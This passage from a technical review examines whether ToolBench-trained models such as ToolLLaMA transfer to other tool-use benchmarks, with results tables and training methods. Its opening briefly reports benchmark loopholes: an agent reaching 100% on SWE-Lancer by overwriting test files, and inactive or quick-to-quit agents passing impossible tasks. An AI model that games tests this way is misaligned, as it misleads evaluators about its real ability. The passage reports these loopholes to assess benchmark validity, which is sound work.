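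The errors were often large, and they raised some scores and lowered others. In τ-bench's airline section, 38% of tasks are intentionally impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and a model passes them if it leaves the database unchanged. A program that did nothing therefore scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks by overwriting the test files. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, website changes since the benchmark's release had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 points.

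Both τ-bench and ToolBench's evaluator, ToolEval, pass some attempts that give up. Training that makes a model quicker to give up could therefore raise its score on both tests and look like transfer. A test of transfer from ToolBench needs a benchmark with different weaknesses as well as different tasks.

Executable checks can fail too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) checked 34 simulated tools from four benchmarks against their documentation and found defects in seven of the tools. In a clinical benchmark, the tool reports that every change to a patient's record succeeded, although by design it never changes anything. The scorer accepts that message as evidence. A model can pass by sending the right request, but the score can't show whether it would notice a failed change.

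In Tool-Veritas, a benchmark by Vaghasiya and colleagues, a program first checks the facts, such as whether a file exists or a calendar has a new entry. An LLM judge then assesses only matters such as the clarity of the reply, and can't overturn a failed check. The benchmark separately records whether a model succeeded at once or after correcting a mistake. Its verdicts matched those of experts in 95.5% of cases.

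Many benchmark makers do little to establish validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower form of benchmark-specific optimisation. When a whole field works on one popular test, researchers keep the methods that raise its score, so the methods come to fit the test even if no team does anything wrong.

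*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a later survey of 55 papers on tests for AI agents, found similar gaps. Of those papers, 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. The correction matters when most attempts fail. If 90% of answers are wrong, a judge that rejects everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Caban also cites an experiment on τ-bench's retail tasks in which success rates differed by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the customer.

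Caban argues that such errors multiply. If a test loses 30% of its validity through poor tasks, 20% through unrealistic simulated users and 25% through unreliable judging, then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. He presents this as a rule of thumb, and it is unclear what 42% of a valid measurement would mean. It also applies to single scores more than to gains. When a base model and its tuned version are run on the same faulty test, many of the errors affect both scores and cancel out in the difference, unless the tuned model learned in training to exploit one of the faults.

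## How ToolBench-trained models do on other tool-use tests

Several teams have tested ToolLLaMA with other APIs, call formats and scorers. The results range from near parity with a specialist model to almost complete failure, and much of that range comes from how each team prompted the model. Only RoTBench also tested the exact base model that ToolLLaMA was trained from, so it gives the clearest evidence of what the training added.

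### APIBench: one call, with documentation supplied

Qin and colleagues ran the first test of transfer themselves, using APIBench, a dataset of 1,645 APIs that load machine-learning models from three online hubs. Each request needs a single call, which the scorer checks without running it. The scorer parses the call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents the function and its arguments, and compares it with the reference API. AST accuracy is the share of calls that match, and the hallucination rate is the share that use APIs not in the dataset.

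The comparison model was Gorilla, a LLaMA model of the same size that APIBench's makers trained on their own data. One version was trained with API documentation in its prompts and the other without. The table gives AST accuracy in per cent, with the hallucination rate in parentheses.

| APIs in the test prompt | Model | HuggingFace | TorchHub | TensorHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | ToolLLaMA | 88.8 (8.7) | 85.9 (14.1) | 88.6 (7.4) |
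| The right one | Gorilla, trained with documentation | 89.3 (7.0) | 93.0 (7.0) | 94.2 (2.0) |
| The right one | Gorilla, trained without it | 44.4 (52.9) | 59.1 (39.2) | 83.2 (13.0) |
| Retrieved | ToolLLaMA | 16.8 (10.6) | 51.2 (15.7) | 40.6 (6.5) |
| Retrieved | Gorilla, trained with documentation | 15.7 (6.4) | 50.0 (5.9) | 41.9 (2.8) |
| Retrieved | Gorilla, trained without it | 10.5 (46.9) | 44.6 (17.2) | 34.3 (20.6) |

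With the right API in the prompt, ToolLLaMA came within 0.5 to 7 points of the stronger Gorilla model, which had trained on these hubs. The task is fairly easy in that set-up because the model mostly has to turn documentation into a valid call, but the Gorilla model trained without documentation still invented more than half of its HuggingFace calls when given the right API. ToolLLaMA can clearly use documentation for unfamiliar APIs. It is less clear whether it learned this from ToolBench, because Qin and colleagues didn't test untuned LLaMA-2.

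ToolLLaMA's score on TorchHub may also be slightly too high. Gorilla's percentages there all fit a test of 186 tasks, but ToolLLaMA's fit totals between 170 and 177 instead, so some tasks seem to be missing from its results. If ToolLLaMA failed those tasks, its accuracy with the right API would be 78% to 82% instead of 86%.

Both models did far worse when a retriever chose the APIs, and the hallucination rates show where they went wrong. On HuggingFace, ToolLLaMA's invented calls rose only from 8.7% to 10.6%. But about 73% of its calls now went to an API that exists and isn't the reference one, up from under 3%. The retriever had usually offered the wrong APIs, or the model had picked the wrong one among them. (HuggingFace hosts many models that do similar jobs, so some of these calls may have been reasonable substitutes.)

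The results with retrieval are also a poor comparison between the two models, because ToolLLaMA used the retriever that Qin and colleagues had trained on ToolBench, while Gorilla used BM25, a standard keyword search. The difference in retrievers alone could explain ToolLLaMA's small lead on two of the hubs.

### API-BLEND: the whole plan in one answer

Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM (2024) got a much worse result from ToolLLaMA in *API-BLEND*. They assembled about 159,000 training examples, largely by converting older collections of human-annotated requests to voice assistants, flight databases and booking services. They trained several models on this data, then compared them with ToolLLaMA on other test sets.

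Their prompt has little in common with ToolBench's. It lists the possible APIs and parameter names, gives three worked examples and a request, and asks for the complete sequence of calls in one answer. The model writes no "thoughts", sees no API responses and has no finishing function.

The main score, API-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's chosen APIs that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct APIs that the model chose). If a request needs two APIs and a model chooses one of them plus two wrong ones, its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.4. Parameter-F1 applies the same calculation to parameters and their values.

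One of the test sets was API-Bank, a benchmark of 314 dialogues with 753 API calls. Basu and colleagues cut each dialogue at several points to make separate tests, and in each test the model must give the calls needed up to that point. The table gives API-F1 for three seven-billion-parameter models. API-Bank's makers trained the third, Lynx, on their own data, so its API-Bank scores don't measure transfer.

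| Test set | Tasks | ToolLLaMA | LLaMA-2 trained on API-BLEND | Lynx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, level 1 | 386 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| API-Bank, level 2 | 71 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| ToolAlpaca | 211 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| SeqToolQA | 358 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Home search | 100 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Booking | 120 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, I1 | 197 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
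| ToolBench, I2 | 197 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| ToolBench, I3 | 97 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

On API-Bank level 1, ToolLLaMA scored 0.11, while a LLaMA-2 model of the same size with different training scored 0.52. But the second model had been trained on this exact prompt, apart from the worked examples, and ToolLLaMA had not. The last three rows suggest that the unfamiliar format lowered ToolLLaMA's score a great deal. It scored between 0.01 and 0.16 on requests from ToolBench itself, even though it had trained on thousands of similar requests and can solve them in its own format.

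The LLaMA-2 trained on API-BLEND had trained on this prompt format but did no better than ToolLLaMA on ToolBench's requests, so something besides the format must make them hard. Length may be one reason, since the team left one model out of these three tests because the prompts exceeded its input limit. Lynx scored 0.33 to 0.50 on the same requests without having trained on API-BLEND. An unfamiliar prompt therefore doesn't make every small tool-use model fail, and ToolLLaMA seems unusually bad at adapting to one.

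The 0.11 figure is a fair guide for a developer who wants to add ToolLLaMA to an existing product, because the product will have its own format. It is nearly useless as a measure of whether ToolLLaMA can identify the right API for a request.

ToolLLaMA did much better on home search and booking, which come from the other benchmark called ToolBench, by Xu and colleagues. On booking, its parameter-F1 was slightly higher than the API-BLEND model's, 0.52 against 0.49. These tasks need seven to nine calls on average, with less than one parameter per call. A model may pick up much of the pattern from the three worked examples.

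Basu and colleagues also compared ToolLLaMA with two large untuned models on test requests from the five datasets behind API-BLEND's training data. None of the three models had trained on the format, and each received three examples.

| Model | API-F1 | Parameter-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Falcon, 180 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.04 |

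This comparison favours ToolLLaMA, and it is better evidence about transfer than the API-Bank result. The proper control would be an untuned LLaMA-2 of the same size, but that model would probably do worse than the version with ten times as many parameters. ToolBench training therefore probably improved ToolLLaMA's choice of APIs even in an unfamiliar format. Part of the gain could come from ToolLLaMA stopping once it has answered, since an untuned model may keep writing and lose precision for every extra API. The average parameter scores are very low for all three models, but on one of the five datasets, SeqMultiWOZ, ToolLLaMA reached 0.40, against 0.25 for Falcon and 0.12 for LLaMA-2.

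### AskToAct: requests with details missing

In *ASKTOACT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models ask the user for missing details, a skill that ToolBench's training data does little to teach. They took complete requests, removed some of the values that the tools require, and checked whether a model would ask for them. In one example, the user wants to video-call a colleague but doesn't give a phone number.

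Another language model, Qwen2-72B, played the user. In the hardest setting, it adopted one of six personalities, including a sceptic who questions why the information is needed and a joker who first gives a wrong answer. The prompt required every tested model to split the task into steps, never guess a missing value, ask one question at a time, and finish with a JSON list of calls.

The team scored the questions and the calls separately:

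- *Intent coverage* is the share of missing details that the model recovers, and *clarification efficiency* is the success rate of its rounds of questions. The *clarification score* is the harmonic mean of the two.
- *Solution completion* is the share of requests for which the model produces a final list of calls.
- *Tool selection* is an F1 score for the chosen APIs.
- *Parameter resolution* is an F1 score over triples of API, parameter and value, so a correct value in the wrong call earns nothing.

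The table shows the results for the personality setting with APIs for Hugging Face models and multimedia. These APIs were new to every model tested, including the team's own.

| Measure (%) | ToolLLaMA | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent coverage | 2.5 | 57.9 | 53.7 |
| Clarification efficiency | 1.7 | 13.8 | 38.0 |
| Clarification score | 2.0 | 22.2 | 44.5 |
| Solution completion | 100.0 | 18.1 | 91.4 |
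| Tool selection | 34.8 | 11.0 | 87.7 |
| Parameter resolution | 0.3 | 3.2 | 56.9 |

The two small models failed in opposite ways. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Meta's conversational version of LLaMA-2, averaged five rounds of questions per request and usually never reached the calls. ToolLLaMA always delivered a list of calls. It also asked questions of some kind, since it went through 1.8 rounds per request, about as many as GPT-4, but it recovered almost none of the missing details.

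ToolLLaMA's lead over the chat model in tool selection on these APIs, 34.8% against 11.0%, may only reflect the chat model's failure to finish requests, rather than a skill that carries over. If unfinished requests count as zero and the scorer averages over requests, the chat model scored about 61% on the requests it finished. If the scorer pools all the calls before computing F1, the figure is nearer 36%. Neither figure is below ToolLLaMA's score, although the chat model may have finished mainly the easy requests.

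The everyday requests in the same study, such as renting a car or renewing a passport, are better evidence of transfer. Zhang and colleagues don't count these as out-of-distribution because their own model trained on similar ones, but the requests came from outside ToolBench, so they also tested ToolLLaMA's transfer. In the personality setting, ToolLLaMA scored 58.3% on tool selection and the chat model 5.0%. The chat model finished 14.4% of these requests, so even the more generous correction raises its score only to about 35%. When the team added distracting APIs with similar meanings to the list, ToolLLaMA's tool-selection score fell only from 62.4% to 58.0%.

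The near-zero parameter score is weak evidence about whether ToolLLaMA can fill in a value it has been given, because exactly one parameter is missing in 247 of the 303 requests for Hugging Face and multimedia APIs, and a model that doesn't obtain it can't get that triple right. ToolLLaMA did fail at clarification, but ToolBench training may not have caused the failure. ToolLLaMA started from plain LLaMA-2, not the chat version, and plain LLaMA-2 may never have been able to question a user. Model size isn't the obstacle, since LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's clarification score on the new APIs rose to 51.4% and its tool selection score to 82.7% when Zhang and colleagues trained it on dialogues with clarifying questions.

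### ToLeaP: a retrained ToolLLaMA on three benchmarks

The strongest claim that ToolBench training doesn't generalise comes from Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *ToLeaP* (a different group from the one behind TP-LLaMA). They built a platform that runs 41 models on a shared set of tool-use benchmarks. They also trained a new ToolLLaMA from the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1, and reported its error rates on three tests:

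- RoTBench, 86.6%. This benchmark scores an answer in three stages: whether the model chose the right tool, whether it identified the right parameters, and whether it filled in the right values. Besides a clean set of tasks, it has four sets with different kinds or degrees of noise, to test robustness.
- Seal-Tools, 22.9%. It checks whether the output has the right structure, then computes precision, recall and F1 for the tools and again for the parameters.
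- BFCL's RapidAPI cases, 25.7%. BFCL reports accuracy for several kinds of task, including single calls, a choice among several functions, parallel calls, conversations, and requests that none of the functions can serve.

The paper gives the BFCL result as "28 out of 70", which would be 40%, but "28" is probably a misprint for 18. Eighteen failures out of 70 is 25.7%, which fits the error rate of above 25% given in the introduction. With only 70 cases, the margin of error is about 10 points either way.

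Chen and colleagues take these errors as a sign that a model which has "mastered" 16,000 APIs can't handle new ones, but an error rate isn't enough to show this without the base model's score for comparison. They also estimate that mistakes in the benchmarks caused at least 10% of the bad cases they examined.

The RoTBench paper's appendix has the missing scores for both generations of ToolLLaMA on the clean set, which appears to have 105 tasks.

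| Model | Right tool (%) | Right parameters (%) | Right values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 29.5 | 15.2 | 8.6 |
| ToolLLaMA from LLaMA-2 | 68.6 | 51.4 | 35.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.8 | 22.9 | 17.1 |
| ToolLLaMA from LLaMA-3.1 | 61.0 | 21.9 | 16.2 |
| ToolACE-8B | 41.0 | 34.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 80.0 | 39.0 | 29.5 |

The original ToolLLaMA filled in the right values on 37 tasks, compared with nine for its base model, LLaMA-2. The gain persisted with noise. Averaged over all five sets, the share of tasks with the right values rose from 5.4% to 24.3%. This is the most favourable comparison of ToolLLaMA with its exact base model on a test other than ToolBench.

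RoTBench favors ToolLLaMA, however, because its call format and instructions match those of ToolBench's training data. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (last row), a newer model more than four times the size, chose the right tool more often than ToolLLaMA but did worse on parameters and values. ToolLLaMA's training on these conventions probably explains the difference, since a small model from 2023 is unlikely to understand parameters better. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored zero on all three measures, so a comparison with the chat version would have made the gain look even larger.

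Chen and colleagues found the reverse mismatch when they tried to revive ToolBench. General models not trained on its data had trouble following its reasoning format.

The new ToolLLaMA gained nothing. Compared with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, it got the tool right on four fewer tasks, and the parameters and the values right on one fewer each. Its 86.6% error rate is therefore about what LLaMA-3.1 would have produced anyway. (The paper names the base model only as "LLaMA-3.1", so it may not have been the Instruct version, but the scores are so close that it probably was.)

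This could mean that a modern base model has nothing left to learn from ToolBench. But the parameter score had room to improve, since ToolACE-8B, the same LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on a different tool-use dataset, got the values right on 27.6% of tasks, although it chose the right tool less often. It would also be surprising if training on thousands of examples in RoTBench's own format had no effect on that score, when the older model's more than tripled. The scores on the noisy sets are also almost identical before and after training. Perhaps the retraining barely changed the model, or the test's prompts didn't draw on what it had learned. Comparing its ToolBench scores before and after retraining would help to decide between these explanations.

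### AnyToolBench: new requests for the same APIs

AnyToolBench, a set of requests that Du and colleagues generated with GPT-4, differs less from ToolBench than the other tests do, because its APIs also come from RapidAPI and an LLM also judges the answers. ToolLLaMA passed 18.9% of the requests, about half GPT-4's rate with ToolLLM's retriever.

ToolLLaMA's low score on the new requests is only four points below the score Du and colleagues measured for it on ToolBench with retrieved APIs. GPT-4 gained about five points in the same comparison. This hints that ToolLLaMA had some advantage on requests in ChatGPT's style, but the shift is barely larger than sampling error could produce, and this comparison also lacks a score for the untuned LLaMA-2.

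### Which skills carry over

The evidence for transfer is strongest for choosing an API from a short list. ToolLLaMA outperformed its base model at this on RoTBench, a far larger untuned LLaMA-2 in API-BLEND's format, and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on everyday requests. APIBench shows that it can also write a simple call from documentation it has never seen, but no one knows how well LLaMA-2 would have done that without the training.

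The evidence that parameter filling transfers is weaker. The large gain on RoTBench came in ToolBench's own format. In API-BLEND's format, ToolLLaMA's parameter-F1 was between 0.35 and 0.52 on home search, booking and SeqMultiWOZ, but at most 0.05 on every other test set that scored parameters. The ability to ask for missing information did not transfer.

All the positive evidence comes from LLaMA-2, which was weak at tool use and had a lot to gain. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct already chose the right tool on RoTBench almost as often as the original ToolLLaMA did, so a developer who starts from a current model will probably gain less. In the table, F1 scores from API-BLEND run from 0 to 1, and all other scores are percentages.

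| Test and measure | Prompt and task | Scorer | Comparison model | ToolLLaMA | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIBench, right API given | Documentation, one call | Syntax-tree match | Gorilla, trained on APIBench | 86–89 | 89–94 |
| API-Bank level 1, choice of APIs | Three examples, all calls at once | F1 against reference | LLaMA-2-7B trained on API-BLEND | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| API-BLEND's own datasets, choice of APIs | Three examples, all calls at once | F1 against reference | Untuned LLaMA-2-70B | 0.27 | 0.11 |
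| AskToAct, new APIs, clarification | Questions to a simulated user, then JSON | Share and efficiency of details recovered | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 2.0 | 22.2 |
| AskToAct, new APIs, tool selection | Questions to a simulated user, then JSON | F1 against reference | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 34.8 | 11.0 |
| RoTBench, right values | ToolBench's format | Match with reference | LLaMA-2-7B, the exact base | 35.2 | 8.6 |
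| RoTBench, right values, newer ToolLLaMA | ToolBench's format | Match with reference | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probable base | 16.2 | 17.1 |
| AnyToolBench, pass rate | RapidAPI tasks written by GPT-4 | LLM judge | GPT-4 with ToolLLM's retriever | 18.9 | 36.6 |

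## Why tuned models fail on new tools and which training carries over

When every correct answer in a training set shares a simple feature, a model can learn to rely on that feature instead of the skill the data is meant to teach. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The shortcut works on test items from the same source but fails where the feature no longer predicts the right answer. Three shortcuts are common in tool use, and several teams have changed the training data or the reward to remove them.

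### Three shortcuts and the calls they produce

The calls below are invented examples of each failure.

| Shortcut | What the new tools require | Call from a tuned model | Correct call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed output format | Calls in JSON only | `Action: find_hotels`, then `Action Input: {"city": "Houston"}` | `{"name": "find_hotels", "arguments": {"city": "Houston"}}` |
| Names instead of descriptions | `fetch_data` queries an outside service, and `load_profile` reads the user's record | `fetch_data(user=42)` | `load_profile(user=42)` |
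| Copied values | A date written as year-month-day | `book_room(date="3 March")` | `book_room(date="2027-03-03")` |

The first call names the right function and city, but a program that expects JSON can't parse it. ToolLLaMA's very low scores on API-BLEND, even on ToolBench's own requests, are consistent with this kind of formatting error.

The second failure occurs when a model relies on what a name meant in training. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has learned to use `fetch_data` to read user records from a database. If a new function with the same name queries an external API, the model may still choose it for user records, regardless of its description. Parameter names can mislead the model in the same way. If `timeout` was always a whole number of seconds in training, the model may write 10 where a new tool requires the text "10s".

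A model trained on requests that a language model wrote to fit an API can easily learn to copy values from the request. Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *FinToolSyn*, call this problem "artificial explicitness". A generator that starts from a share-price tool writes a request for the price of "Apple (AAPL)", which already contains the stock symbol in the form the tool needs. A real investor might ask whether a portfolio is safe after news that Warren Buffett has sold some shares, and the model must then work out the company and its symbol.

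Tuned models also invent parameters and values. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows a run in which a model had to find a person's sibling. The model added an `output_format` parameter that the tool didn't have, then asked for a "parent", although the tool accepted only values from a fixed list that included "father" and "mother".

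### Hammer: replacing names with random strings

Lin and colleagues tested the reliance on names directly by replacing every function and parameter name in the Seal-Tools benchmark with a random string. The performance of xLAM-1B-fc, a small model tuned for function calling, dropped significantly, even though the descriptions still contained everything it needed. Some of the drop may have occurred because random strings are harder to reproduce exactly than ordinary words.

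Their remedy was to make the same replacement during training. For each masked example, they

1. replaced the function and parameter names with random strings,
2. randomised the default values and moved them into the descriptions, and
3. changed the names in the correct answer to match.

A model can't predict these answers from familiar names, so it has to use the descriptions. The team also added 7,500 examples that left out the right function, so the correct answer was an empty list. They had found that training on function calls alone made models worse at noticing when no function fits. In trials with 10,000 total examples, overall results were best when about a tenth were of this kind.

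The resulting models, called Hammer, lost much less performance when the test names were random, as expected from models trained on random names. Scores on benchmarks with ordinary names are better evidence of whether the training carries over. The table gives combined F1 scores for functions and parameters, in per cent.

| Test | DeepSeek-Coder 7B, untuned | xLAM-7B, from DeepSeek-Coder | DeepSeek-Coder 7B with Hammer training | Qwen2-7B, untuned | Hammer-7B, from Qwen2 |
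|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, level 1 | 56.7 | 80.7 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 85.8 |
| API-Bank, level 2 | 39.6 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 49.5 | 66.4 |
| ToolAlpaca | 20.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 48.1 | 59.9 |
| Seal-Tools | 65.5 | 76.9 | 93.2 | 77.5 | 91.7 |
| Nexus Raven | 46.5 | 57.5 | 83.4 | 63.5 | 77.4 |
| Average | 45.7 | 67.7 | 74.9 | 59.8 | 76.2 |

The second and third columns are the most useful comparison. Both models started from DeepSeek-Coder and trained on the same 60,000 function-calling examples, so the main differences are the masking and the added examples with no suitable function. Ordinary training raised the average by 22 points, and Hammer's changes added another 7. Compared with ordinary training, Hammer training scored 26 points higher on Nexus Raven and 16 higher on Seal-Tools, but 4 to 6 points lower on API-Bank. Names carry information, so a model that has learned to ignore them probably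 loses some accuracy on tests whose names resemble those in its training data.

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen2 model on Seal-Tools data, varying only the share of masked examples, and tested it on both Seal-Tools and API-Bank. More masking improved the results on API-Bank, but too much slowed learning on Seal-Tools. A developer who tested only on Seal-Tools would have chosen too little masking for API-Bank.

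### Interfaces that leave out what the model needs

Some failures on new tools aren't caused by shortcuts. Suppose a model calls a payment service and receives only a timeout. If the payment failed, the model should try again, but if the payment went through, trying again would charge the customer twice.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, defines this kind of ambiguity formally. Let *h* and *h*′ be two possible histories, O(*h*) what the interface shows the model after *h*, and A(*h*) the set of safe next actions. The interface is ambiguous when

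O(*h*) = O(*h*′) and A(*h*) ∩ A(*h*′) = ∅.

The model receives the same input in both cases, and no action is safe in both, so training can't guarantee the right choice. The interface can fix this by reporting which case occurred or by making one action safe in both. For example, a payment service could recognise a repeated request and charge only once.

Wang measured such changes with models from three families on six workloads. Each comparison changed only the interface and kept the task, underlying system, injected failure and model the same. Letting a model resume an interrupted call raised the recovery rate from 0 to 100%, and so did storing the call's state where it would survive a crash. These two results mostly confirm that the model couldn't have recovered without help, so the other effects are more informative. Interfaces that handled side effects explicitly reduced duplicate actions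 by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe ones by 50.0. Giving the model a way to verify the outcome reduced false final reports by 27.8 points, though the benefit varied widely between models.

Wang tested general models rather than models tuned on one benchmark, and didn't test renamed tools or new call formats, so the results don't measure shortcut learning. They do show that a poor result on new tools isn't always a failure to generalise. A model trained on ToolBench's lookups, where repeating a call usually does no harm, may need a better interface rather than more training before it can handle payments.

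### GenTool: familiar and unfamiliar requests and tools

A test item can pair a new tool with a request the model has seen before, or a new request with a tool it has seen. *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts its test items into four groups, according to whether the request and the correct tool appeared in training.

They started from 800 single-tool requests in UltraTool, an existing dataset. GPT-4o wrote weaker versions of the tools, such as a restaurant search that returns the ten best restaurants but not their cuisines, and new requests that the weaker tools could serve. Training examples then came in pairs:

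- In a *zero-to-one* pair, the request first appears with no useful tool, so the model should answer directly. It then appears with a useful tool, which the model should call.
- In a *weak-to-strong* pair, the request first appears with only the weaker tool, then with both, and the model should switch to the better one.

The model also learned to rank the available tools and then write a call for the top one. After this training, LLaMA-3.1-8B chose the right tool in 90.2% of cases, up from 40.5%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4o. A version trained on only one example from each pair reached 60.5%.

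The table gives GenTool's average lead, in percentage points, over the strongest alternative training method in choosing the right tool for each part of the four-way split.

| | Tool seen in training | Tool not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Request seen in training | 34.1 | 18.4 |
| Request not seen in training | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The lead almost disappears on new requests. In this test, the correct answer to a "seen" request has changed since training. For instance, the model may have learned to answer the request directly but now has a suitable tool. GenTool's pairs seem to teach a model to check the current list of tools instead of repeating an earlier answer. That is useful when a company adds a tool to an existing assistant, but narrower than the skill of using new tools for new requests. The unseen tools also came from the same dataset and generator as the training tools.

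LLaMA-3.1-8B got 17.1% correct after training only on examples built from the test's own requests and tools, compared with 40.5% without this training. Mistral-7B fell from 45.3% to 11.6%. The paper interprets this as a sign that models memorise tools instead of understanding them. The experiment's design probably contributed, since most of those examples paired a test request with an answer that was right only until the better tool became available.

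ToolLLaMA took the same test without further training. Its format accuracy was 99.4%, so a fixed format was clearly not its problem. But it chose the right tool in only 17.7% of cases, about as often as a random choice among the five tools and a direct answer would. ToolLLaMA had chosen tools fairly well on several other tests, but the five candidates in this one were deliberately similar.

### ToolRL: imitation against reinforcement learning

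Fine-tuning on worked examples can teach a model their incidental features, whereas reinforcement learning doesn't require it to copy how an example reaches the correct call. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same 4,000 examples. Half came from ToolACE, a general tool-use dataset, a quarter from xLAM's data, and a quarter from Hammer's masked data.

The examples include the correct calls for each step, so a program can compute the reward without an LLM judge. It is

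reward = *F* + (6*M*/*S* − 3),

where *F* is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise, *M* measures how well the model's calls match the correct ones, and *S* is the highest possible value of *M*. The total can range from −3 to 4. *M* is the sum of three parts:

- for tool names, the number that appear in both the model's calls and the correct ones, divided by the number that appear in either;
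- for parameter names, the same ratio for each correct call, added up;
- for values, the number of parameters with exactly the right value.

Suppose the correct call is `book_room(city="Houston", nights=2)` and the model writes `book_room(city="Houston", days=2)`. The correct tool name earns 1. The two calls share one of three distinct parameter names, which earns 1/3, and the correct city earns 1. *M* is then 7/3 and *S* is 4, so the second part of the reward is 0.5. The correct format adds 1, for a total of 1.5. This partial credit lets the model learn from an almost correct call. Training used GRPO, with four attempts at each example.

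The table gives overall accuracy in per cent. "Imitation" means ordinary fine-tuning.

| Test and model | Untuned | Imitation, 400 examples | Imitation, 4,000 examples | GRPO, 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.2 | 40.7 | 46.2 |
| BFCL, Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 34.1 | 42.0 | 53.0 |
| BFCL, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 34.1 | 36.5 | 58.4 |
| BFCL, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 41.2 | 44.2 | 44.1 |
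| API-Bank, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.7 | 53.6 | 47.1 | 63.2 |
| API-Bank, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.6 | 52.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| API-Bank, Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 50.6 | 47.1 | 64.7 |
| API-Bank, Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5 | 52.8 | 43.9 | 59.1 |

GRPO beat imitation training on the same examples in seven of the eight rows and tied in the eighth. It also used far more computation, since the model made four attempts at every example in each of 15 passes. GRPO's gain over no training was smallest, about 2 points, for the strongest model on API-Bank.

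Ten times as many examples for imitation lowered the API-Bank score of all four models, which looks like overfitting. But the same change raised all four BFCL scores, so the extra examples didn't harm transfer in general. (The BFCL results for the 3B and 7B Qwen models after 400 examples are identical in nearly every category, which suggests a copying error in the paper.)

A second experiment gives stronger evidence of overfitting. Qian and colleagues applied GRPO to four models that had already been trained to imitate 400 examples. All four earned higher rewards during training than the same models trained with GRPO alone, but did worse on both benchmarks. The gap was largest for Qwen2.5-7B on BFCL, where it scored 39.3% with imitation first and 58.4% with GRPO alone. Early imitation apparently helped the models fit the training examples at the expense of other tasks.

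Qwen2.5-7B was also tested on Bamboogle, where each question requires several searches and only the final answer is scored. It got 69.6% before training, 30.4% after imitating 4,000 examples and 72.0% after GRPO. Reinforcement learning barely improved this model's search ability, but it avoided the drop caused by imitation.

### Environments that a program builds

ToolRL's reward requires a correct call for every step. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement with a method called FTRL. FTRL starts with a question made up of smaller questions and automatically creates a tool for each smaller question. It then merges overlapping tools, gives them more complicated parameters, adds unnecessary tools as distractions and turns everything into Python functions that run on the team's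 own computers. The tools therefore don't depend on outside services that could fail, and the program has the answer to each smaller question.

If a model makes *p* calls and solves *q* of the smaller questions, its reward is 2*q*/(*p* + 1). Solving one question earns 1 with one call and 0.5 with three. Steps without a call have separate rules, including a penalty for format errors and a reward for a correct final answer. That reward shrinks with each question left unsolved.

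The team trained several Qwen models on 2,215 such environments and tested them on 200 of their own tasks and three outside benchmarks. One of these, ToolHop, asks questions that require a chain of tool calls, each using the previous result. The table shows the results with GRPO, in per cent. Both Qwen3 models ran in non-reasoning mode.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | After | Qwen3-8B before | After | Qwen3-14B before | After |
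|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own tasks | 26.0 | 46.8 | 23.5 | 49.5 | 30.0 | 51.8 |
| ToolHop | 12.0 | 29.7 | 28.5 | 38.9 | 24.2 | 38.3 |
| τ-bench | 5.9 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 23.4 | 13.7 | 24.3 |
| RoTBench, right values | 15.4 | 19.0 | 22.2 | 27.1 | 20.7 | 22.5 |

ToolHop is fairly similar to the training tasks. It also breaks questions into parts and runs its tools locally, and several of the same researchers built it. The customer conversations in τ-bench are much less similar, so the Qwen3 models' gains of 11 to 13 points there are better evidence of a general skill. For Qwen3-8B, the transfer ratio is 13.2/26.1, or about 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B gained almost as much on the team's own tasks but only 1 point on τ-bench, so the same training can transfer well with one base model and hardly at all with another.

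### ToolMaster: trying tools before using them

Gao and colleagues trained on ToolBench's own requests with a method called ToolMaster. The idea is to let a model test an unfamiliar tool before relying on it, as a person might try a new program with sample data. Training has two stages:

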